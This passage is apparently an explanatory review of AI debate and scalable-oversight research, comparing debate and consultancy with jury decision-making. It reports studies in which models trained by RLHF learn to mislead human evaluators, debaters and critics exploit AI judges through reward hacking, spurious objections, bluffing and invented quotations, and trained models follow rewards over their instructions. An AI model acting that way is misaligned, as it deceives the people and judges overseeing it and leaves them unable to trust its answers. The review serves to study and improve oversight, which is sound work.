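Advisers seem to have been more persuasive when arguing for the true answer only if participants already felt confident. This makes sense if people test an adviser's reasons against what they know, since confident people know more. On the questions where participants felt least sure, and so most needed advice, a false answer was at least as persuasive as a true one.

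Conversation may still help people recognise a good answer. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer. Among people who never learned the correct answers, these messages were persuasive 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. In conversation, advisers were persuasive 81% of the time when right and 48% when wrong. Conversation therefore made advisers much more persuasive, especially when they were right. These figures are less certain than those in the table because each adviser in this comparison was either always right or always wrong, so participants may have been reacting to the adviser's other answers.

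The fourth experiment, in which participants did learn the correct answers, compared human advisers with GPT-5, a more recent OpenAI model. If advisers were right half the time, the percentages in the table imply that people who disagreed with GPT-5 would end up right (78% + 37%) ÷ 2, or 57.5%, of the time, compared with 66% for people who disagreed with a human adviser. GPT-5 was more persuasive, at about 70% against 49%, but would leave people less accurate. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in consultancy. However, the persuasive benefit of being right did not differ reliably between the two kinds of adviser, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

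Length and flattery could make an adviser more persuasive without making it more often right. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. Across the experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, and an adviser can flatter a listener whichever answer it is defending.

The results for human advisers are also a reason not to generalise from Carro and colleagues' models. The advisers had first answered the questions themselves, and they were about as persuasive when defending their own answer (50%) as when arguing against it (48%). They did best, at 74%, when arguing for the right answer after initially giving a wrong one, perhaps because they understood why the wrong answer was tempting and could explain what was wrong with it. They did worst, at 26%, when arguing for a wrong answer after initially giving the right one. The groups were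 small and the evidence for this pattern is only borderline, but it suggests that believing a claim is neither necessary nor sufficient for arguing it well.

### Models that learn to sound right

In these experiments, the researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. A model could also learn to mislead people without being told to. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can reward answers that merely sound true. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy with this risk in mind.

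Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under a standard version of the training. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their decisions with the known answers. One set of questions came from QuALITY, the reading test Khan and colleagues used, and the other was a set of programming problems.

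After the training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, meaning how often they accepted a wrong answer, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. In the consultancy formula, w increased because incorrect answers became more convincing. Wen and colleagues call the result unintended sophistry, since nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone.

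Khan and colleagues' best-of-N selection also rewarded arguments for winning a judge's approval, yet it made judges more accurate in debate. The opponent could explain the difference, since a convincing mistake is less likely to succeed if someone who knows the story replies to it. But the two studies also differ in other ways. Training can change how a model argues, while best-of-N selection only chooses between drafts the model would have written anyway. Using reinforcement learning to train debaters to win would test the effect of an opponent more directly.

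### Advisers who may change their minds

An opponent can also be a collaborator. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with two AI models that had independently given different answers to an expert-level question. In the collaborative version of debate, both models tried to find the correct answer, whereas ordinary debate required each to keep defending its own. On each turn, they identified exactly what they disagreed about, decided which of them had the better argument on each point, and either kept their own answer or adopted the other's. After at most five turns, a weaker model gave the final answer.

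On average, this weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time after the two models collaborated, 57.0% after it read separate explanations from them, and 49.2% after they debated. Having the models defend fixed positions was therefore worse on average than having them not interact at all, though these questions involved no hidden text and may have been too difficult for the judge to follow. With a stronger judge, the advantage of collaboration disappeared.

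Jiang and colleagues then tested whether persuasiveness mattered in the collaborative version. One of the two models wrote one, two or four drafts on each turn, and the other model picked the draft it found most persuasive, whether or not it was true. The table shows the judge's accuracy on 126 graduate-level science questions.

| Number of drafts | GPT-4o made more persuasive | Claude Sonnet 4 made more persuasive |
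|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 66.7% |

The largest change is five questions out of 126, which could easily be chance. One reason may be that the advisers had to persuade each other more than the judge. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the weak judges then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether they agreed on the right answer. Another expert should be harder to mislead than a weak judge, but if one adviser misled the other, the judge almost never corrected the mistake.

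The test was also fairly mild, since Jiang and colleagues used at most four drafts, whereas Khan and colleagues used as many as 32. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the test in ordinary debate, so it is unclear whether persuasiveness would have mattered more if the advisers had been opponents. They also assume that the advisers follow the instruction to look for the truth. An adviser that wanted a particular answer to win would only have to persuade its colleague, because the judge would nearly always accept the answer they agreed on.

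## How presentation and prior belief sway debate judges

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges could rely on quotations that a program had checked against the story, but jurors rarely have such help. Jurors also bring their own opinions to the case and listen to advocates who choose their words for effect. Later experiments show how debate judges perform in conditions more like those jurors face.

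### Detective stories with a known culprit

The experiment by Liu and colleagues most resembles a trial. They used four short detective stories, including one about a diamond necklace that disappears during a party. To make the choice difficult, they paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious.

The debaters had the whole story and were told not to invent evidence. Each first set out the facts that suited its side, much as in an opening statement, then argued that its suspect was guilty, and finally answered its opponent. The analysis covered 369 people, who each read one debate without seeing the story and earned an extra $0.50 if they identified the culprit.

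In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues altered how one side presented its case, in ways meant to exploit known weaknesses in human judgment, but kept the underlying story the same. On average, the alterations moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points).

The researchers altered the case against the culprit about as often as the case against the innocent suspect, so the effects on accuracy cancelled out. Judges were right between 51% and 52% of the time with or without the alterations. But the published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the researchers altered the case against the culprit, and only about 43% when they altered the case against the innocent suspect.

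Even without alterations, these judges did barely better than chance, whereas Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time after debates. The tempting innocent suspects and the lack of verified quotations may both have lowered these judges' accuracy. Unsure judges may also be easier to sway by presentation.

The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt at manipulation, because Liu and colleagues filtered the altered debates. They tested each one on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Training a debater to win might select for effective manipulation in a similar way, but they did not test that.

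The experiment also can't show which of the four kinds of alteration worked. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Judges chose the first speaker's side 71% of the time when neither case was altered, 67% when the first speaker's case was altered, and 50% when the second speaker's was. Compared with no alteration, altering a case seems to have helped only the second speaker, though this pattern could be partly chance because only 72 people read unaltered debates.

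The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They were no more accurate, because the altered side was right about half the time, so distrusting it didn't show them who took the necklace. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have found a side more biased because they had already rejected it. Among those who read an unaltered debate, 49% still reported biased debating.

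### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the gap was larger, at 75% versus 32%. Engel and colleagues found the opposite with mock jurors, who gave more weight to the evidence they heard last.

However, the stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first were always the same two, and they may have been easier. The table gives results for the participants who explained their choice.

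| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Chose the culprit | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% | 72% |
| The diamond necklace | First | 66% | 66% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 49% |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 71% |

The first speaker clearly did better in three of the four stories, which could mean that going first helps but could also be chance. If order had no effect and one suspect in each story looked guiltier, that suspect's accuser would still speak first in at least three of the four stories about 31% of the time. The six AI models chose the first speaker's suspect in only 9 of their 24 judgments of the unaltered debates, so the arguments themselves did not obviously favour that side. Repeating each debate with the speakers in the opposite order would show more clearly whether order matters.

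AI judges may have their own preferences about speaking order. In experiments by Carro and colleagues (2025) on moral dilemmas and contentious questions, an AI judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of debaters. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said, but the first could not answer the second's last argument. The questions had no right answers, so the experiments could not measure how this bias affected accuracy.

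Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference in accuracy between debates where the speakers took turns and debates where they wrote at the same time. This doesn't rule out an order effect on individual verdicts, because if the correct side speaks first half the time, a preference for the first or second speaker helps that side in some debates and hurts it in others.

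### Physical evidence in the necklace story

Liu and colleagues analysed 242 written explanations. The 56 people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests telling judges to look for physical clues, but the result depends almost entirely on one story.

Of those 56 people, 53 had read about either the quarterback or the necklace. In the quarterback story, people who cited physical evidence were right less often than those who didn't (63% against 76%). In the necklace story, they were right more often (85% against 25%). The culprit in the necklace story was a guest whose pointed heels dented the carpet. The innocent suspect was a colonel, and many people reasoned that he could easily have hidden the necklace in the large pockets of his baggy suit. The dents were a dull clue that pointed away from the more obvious suspect,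 like the direction in which Owen's neighbour's fence fell.

But people who had chosen the woman in heels for any reason would probably mention the dents when asked to explain, so the correlation may partly reflect the verdict they had already reached. People who cited physical evidence were also no less swayed by the altered presentation. They chose the altered side 69% of the time, compared with about 60% for the others.

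Only 11 of the 242 people gave motive, character or sympathy as their main reason, while 92 gave opportunity, such as access or an alibi. But the students in Hastie's civil cases often supplied motives missing from the evidence. The 242 people may still have constructed stories, since a short explanation given after a decision is weak evidence of how someone reached it.

### Judges with strong beliefs

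Most participants probably didn't care who took the necklace. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied questions on which people already had strong opinions. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and then judged the claims again. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

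| Judges and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views, debate | 64% | 71% |
| Sceptical views, debate | 62% | 69% |
| Mainstream views, consultancy | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical views, consultancy | 59% | 64% |

The two groups started with similar accuracy, so holding the right general view evidently did not make judges much more accurate on specific claims. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

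Debate helped both groups about equally. Consultancy seems to have harmed only the people with mainstream views, but debate's advantage over consultancy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.13), so we don't yet have good reason to think that sceptics are harder to mislead.

Advice can lower accuracy even when true advice is more persuasive than false advice. In the consultancies where the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, judges switched 75% of the time when they had started out wrong and 51% of the time when they had started out right. Accuracy still fell from 63% to 59% because more judges had started with the right answer than the wrong one. About 62 answers changed from wrong to right, and about 71 changed from right to wrong.

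More generally, let p be the share of judges who start out right. Let c be how often a correct consultant changes a mistaken judge's mind, and w how often an incorrect consultant changes a correct judge's mind. If the consultant always argues against the judge's first answer,

accuracy afterwards = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

This is an improvement only if p is below c ÷ (c + w), which is about 60% here. The same consultants would have raised judges from 50% accuracy to about 62%. So an adviser can help people who know little about a subject and harm people who know more.

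Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate also left judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, so after consultancies judges would have scored better by ignoring their own confidence.

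### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also focused on prior beliefs in a larger experiment with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. For instance, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would tend to accept a false claim that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

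After a debate between two copies of a strong AI model, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be chance. But the debate group had started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, too few for the 9-point gap in final accuracy to be reliable. The improvement within the debate group is firmer evidence that debate helps, and Rahman and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

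Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no particular starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that change was not quite significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Several of the larger models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had little to gain from hearing the truth defended, but a good argument against it could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

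The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. Debate helped some of these judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50% to 60%. But the researchers had told these judges both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so their changes of answer may partly reflect how they balanced those instructions.

### Voting and discussion

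Juries decide as groups, and Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining judgments. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

Majority voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges already have. When each judge is right 61% of the time, the majority is right about 66% of the time, but when each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 43% of the time.

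People's votes roughly followed this pattern. Before reading a debate, individuals were right a little less than half the time, and majority votes were right 43.1% of the time. Afterward, individuals were right about 61% of the time and majority votes 62.5%. Most of the improvement came from the debate, and majority voting added little.

Weighting votes by confidence produced the best result, 65.3%, but that is only two more correct groups out of 72 than ordinary voting. The method works only if confident people tend to be right. In this experiment, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so weighting by confidence could have made groups less accurate.

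Discussion did not improve accuracy either. People who talked the case over were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. This gives reason to doubt that deliberation will correct individual jurors' mistakes, though these discussions lasted only 3 to 10 minutes.

Carro and colleagues used panels of three or seven AI judges to see who changed their minds. They told some judges to hold a true belief and others a false one. The next table shows how often judges in the minority after the debate switched answers during the discussion that followed.

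| Panel | Correct judges who gave up the right answer | Mistaken judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of identical models, the wrong answer seems to have been more persuasive than the right one. Carro and colleagues suggest that this may challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result may also have arisen because models with a false belief followed their instructions more rigidly. After allowing for confidence, the difference in the three-judge panels was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and the reversal in varied panels was reliable only with seven judges. The varied panels also differed from the identical ones in both the models and the demographic personas they used.

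The evidence that judges conformed to the majority is stronger. In three-judge panels of one model, 25% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Many juries must also reach a unanimous verdict, and the last holdout at Mark Jensen's first trial eventually voted to convict. The verdict alone does not reveal whether a holdout gave in because of a better argument or because they were outnumbered.

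### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Unlike Carro and colleagues' debaters, Khan and colleagues' debaters had a private text to quote from, and much of their value to the judge may have come from finding the right passage. Kenton and colleagues had already examined this difference in 2024, using AI judges and nine sets of questions.

When only the debaters could read an article, most judges did better after a debate than on their own. When everyone saw the same material, as in mathematics, coding and logic questions, judges still did better after debate than after consultancy, but little or no better than when they answered alone. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse after a debate. Debate may work best with judges that need help but are capable enough to use it.

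Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat, since half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues found that when consultants argued for the answer they would have chosen, judges were about as likely to believe a wrong consultant as a right one. In the corresponding debates, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones.

The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker in these experiments than in those of Khan and colleagues. Accuracy rose somewhat with more persuasive debaters when an article was hidden from the judge, but showed no clear trend when nothing was hidden. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts did not significantly improve accuracy. If stronger debaters help mainly by finding better quotations, their extra skill should matter less when the judge can see everything.

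### Judges who check and judges who take someone's word

A critic can point out a mistake that a judge may overlook even when the judge can see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when this helps. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. Neither was assigned an answer to defend. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

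The study tested five pairings of debater and judge. In three, the judge scored between 7 and 16 points higher after hearing a critic as well as the model that had proposed the solution. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions with the critic than without it, and rejected about as many right ones.

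Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. A judge that merely summarises the critic's view treats it as testimony. The table shows how often judges had worked through their own check when they gave a correct verdict.

| Judge | Critic helped? | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
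|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Yes | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | No | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 67% | 53% |

The last two judges checked less once they had a critic, but it is less clear that this is why they failed to improve. Their critics were no better than they were, so copying the critic would not have helped. The successful judges scored within 3 points of their critics, about what they would have scored by always agreeing with them. The critics' advantage over the judges could therefore explain the results without the second condition. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions failed together and that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Pairing a judge that rarely checks with a much better critic would help separate the two conditions.

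In these tasks, one good objection was enough, and further exchanges added nothing measurable. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

Checking should matter more when a critic might be dishonest. Suppose a critic says that a program fails when the input is zero. A judge can test this by working through the program with that input, whatever the critic's motives. A judge who doesn't check needs to know how often the critic objects to correct programs. If the critic objects to 80% of wrong programs and 20% of right ones, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the program being wrong. If the critic is trying to win and objects to every program, the ratio is 1 and the objection alone provides no evidence.

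Jurors can seldom make such checks, so they have to judge how far to trust a witness. Hastie and Pennington thought jurors give this question too little weight. The careless AI judges made a related mistake by accepting a claim without examining its content or the reliability of its source. The comparison is loose, because Elasky and colleagues did not measure how well their judges assessed a critic's reliability.

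The remedies also differ. A judge of a programming debate can ignore the critic's reputation and test the claim, but Jeffrey Deskovic's jurors could not test the detectives' claims in this way because they had no complete recording of his interviews.

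## Training debaters to win

Nobody had trained the critics in those programming debates to win, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and behavior that earns a high reward becomes more likely. When the reward is a judge's approval, a model can earn more by being right more often or by persuading the judge to approve more of its mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to collect rewards without doing the task well. Judge exploitation is reward hacking that takes advantage of a judge's systematic errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges with no special training were easy to exploit even on school mathematics.

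### Telling better answers from exploitation

Rewards alone cannot show which of these a model has learned. Let a be how often a solver's answer is correct, c how often the judge approves a correct answer, and w how often the judge approves a wrong one. Then

average reward = a × c + (1 − a) × w

In the invented example below, a solver's reward rises from 66% to 75% in two different ways.

| Solver | Accuracy (a) | Right answers approved (c) | Wrong answers approved (w) | Reward | Judge's reliability |
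|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% | 0.62 |
| Learns mathematics | 75% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 0.60 |
| Learns to exploit the judge | 60% | 90% | 52.5% | 75% | 0.42 |

Researchers therefore track accuracy, reward and the judge's errors separately, which requires questions with known answers. The last column is a common measure of those errors, the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if the judge is always wrong. If r is the average reward,

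reliability = (c − w) × √(a(1 − a) ÷ (r(1 − r)))

A solver that replaces a wrong answer with a right one gains c − w on average. Training can therefore improve a solver even if the judge makes many mistakes, as long as the judge approves right answers clearly more often than wrong ones.

### The first attempts

Radhakrishnan described the first attempt to train debaters for this purpose in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debaters, versions of Anthropic's Claude 2, argued about stories hidden from the judge, taken from the reading test that Khan and colleagues also used. Each wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. Training rewarded the debater whose answer the judge preferred and penalised the other.

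Radhakrishnan trained the judge as well as the debaters, using the correct answers. The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Each of these figures is an average over weak and strong debaters, so the improvement seems to have come from the judge. For any given version of the judge, stronger debaters made no clear difference to accuracy. Accuracy depended heavily on whether one debater was stronger than the other, as it did with the unequal lawyers in the earlier example, although training made the judge less vulnerable to this.

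Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the same reading test but kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. They first adjusted the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, using human verdicts, because it had been agreeing with consultants 72% of the time. The debater, a much smaller model, wrote two versions of each speech, and training moved it towards the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

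Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. After consultants were trained, the judge sided with them 50% of the time, up from 36%. But their training didn't make the judge more accurate, so their persuasiveness must have increased about as much when they were wrong as when they were right.

The debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story after training as before. The consultants seem to have quoted less, though that result was barely significant. They mostly repeated the same quotations. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with a different judge, but consultants' success carried over much less reliably. This suggests the consultants had partly learned what worked on one judge.

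Arnesen and colleagues also tested what the opponent contributed, using two procedures that fall between consultancy and debate.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| Both sides' cases, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both sides' cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's 9-point advantage came from hearing both sides. Debates without replies were just as accurate. Debate seems to have worked here mainly because the true side had better quotations, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected it to work because lies are hard to defend against refutation.

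### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), trained models on competition mathematics, where nothing is hidden from the judge. One model at Google DeepMind acted as both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which responded to it. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

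The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
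| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Solver alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the single solver's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also uses only four runs with a critic, three without one, and one trained on correct answers.

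The results after the peak matter more than the 2-point difference. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. Someone without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and not known when to stop training. With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer.

The single solver had learned to influence the judge with text that added nothing to the mathematics. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge also checked less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, the judge kept working through the solution step by step.

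Comparing two solutions did not give the same protection. When the judge chose the better of two attempts by the solver, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. Arnesen and colleagues' judge had benefited from seeing both sides together, but one side was always right. Two attempts by the same solver may both be wrong, and neither points out the other's mistakes.

The models also learned to follow their rewards over their instructions. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both kinds of critic ended up objecting to almost everything, because they received higher rewards when the judge rejected the solution. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solved the problems about as well as other solvers. Khan and colleagues' debaters sometimes conceded when they had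 to defend a wrong answer, but these results suggest that training may remove this reluctance.

### Why the critics needed word limits

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same experiment, compares the ideal critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the case whatever the truth. The critic is even allowed to lie, because the developers discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think a solver that must withstand the harshest possible objections should learn to give answers without flaws.

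This works only if the objections succeed more often against wrong answers than right ones. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the judge favoured length, so the critic's replies became much longer, it soon won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, c and w are both close to zero, and a solver gains almost nothing by being right.

Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critics for writing more than 50, 100 or 150 words, though critics could reason privately at any length. The limits kept the two roles balanced but may have prevented critics from explaining subtle mistakes. Even with a limit, critics relied partly on emphatic language and quibbles about the wording of problems. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

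Being right was not enough to convince the judge either. In a separate test, a critic trained with the correct answers learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

Letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with the normal judge but helped with a weaker one. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics then bluffed more and sometimes invented quotations. The reply brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

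### When critics win with spurious objections

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems and got a more mixed result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected correct solutions more often.

These findings are compatible if the judge still preferred right answers. For example, a judge that approved 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would reject most right answers, but correcting a mistake would still raise a solver's chance of approval by 30 percentage points, on average. An experimenter would have to measure both accuracy and the judge's verdicts to detect both the improvement and the exploitation.

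Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the model's starting accuracy. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so they had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic has a real mistake to find in only one debate out of 20, so it can seldom win honestly. If 70% are correct, it has a real mistake to find in six debates out of 20.

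The difficulty of the problems probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in the Google DeepMind runs without word limits, the critic still learned to exploit the judge on problems just as hard as those in the main experiment. The experiments also used different models and judges. Running the easier problems with strict word limits would help separate these explanations.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. For *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models in another form of debate, using questions with checkable answers about long texts. They report that this form of debate failed even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

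### Do stronger critics help?

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment separated the effect of having a critic from the effect of making the critic stronger. They used best-of-N selection, which Khan and colleagues had used to make debaters more persuasive, to imitate training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers could then select more strongly for solutions the judge approved, for critiques that lowered the judge's approval, or for both.

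Selecting solutions to programming problems by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, as it did for formal mathematical proofs. But replacing the ordinary critic with the best of ten made almost no difference on either task or on visual puzzles. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped with programming and the puzzles, but not with the proofs.

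In one published example, a stronger critique helped a judge reject an incorrect program. The program used a formula that gave 6 for a small test case, where the correct answer is 5. The weaker critique also gave 6 and wrongly concluded that the formula worked for this case. With that critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique gave 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The stronger critique therefore reached the right verdict through a faulty calculation, which the judge does not seem to have detected.

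Arcadia Alignment suggests that the questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter, or that the selection was too mild. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and stronger selection made the estimates noisier, so the analysis could have missed a small benefit. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one.

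In the Google DeepMind researchers' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The results may differ because selection only picks among existing drafts, one question at a time, while training can teach a solver habits that work on every question, including ways around a critic that never changes. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that solvers learn a judge's weaknesses in this general way more easily than they learn mathematics. Solvers' gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than their gains in correct answers.

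### From mathematics to past events

A jury's verdict decides the defendant's case, so it doesn't help a wrongly convicted defendant that juries are right on average. In debate training, each verdict is only a small part of the feedback that shapes a solver, so training can tolerate many wrong verdicts as long as c is well above w. Wells and colleagues' solver improved even while the judge was rejecting much of its correct work.

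Criticism is also unusually effective in mathematics, because a single wrong step can invalidate a proof and a judge can check that step without trusting anyone. In a dispute about the past, an objection usually changes the odds without settling the matter. Showing that Owen's van already had a dent would weaken Mara's case, but it would not show why the fence fell. If nobody recorded the decisive fact, training cannot help an advocate find it.

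The judge then has to rely more on plausibility. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer to check them against. If advocates can make false accounts almost as smooth as true ones, c and w will be close together, and training will mostly reward better storytelling. The mathematics results give little reason for optimism, since critics learned to win with bad arguments even where the judge could have checked every step.

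This would also be hard to detect without an answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth, which would reveal mistakes that only the weaker judge makes. But if both judges preferred complete stories with clear motives, a debater that exploited this preference would seem to be improving. Agreement between trial judges and juries is limited as evidence of accuracy for the same reason, since both may share a preference for such stories.

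Adding more judges has a similar problem. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer a discussion towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps only if its members mostly have different blind spots.

The reading experiments resemble a trial more than the mathematics ones do, because their questions often concern what happened and why. The questions also had known answers, and a program could check the quotations. Detective stories like those Liu and colleagues used would be a harder test, since a false accusation can be very plausible. Researchers could train debaters on some stories, then test on others whether judges find the culprit more often. Even then, detective writers normally make sure that the clues are sufficient, and nobody does that for a real crime.
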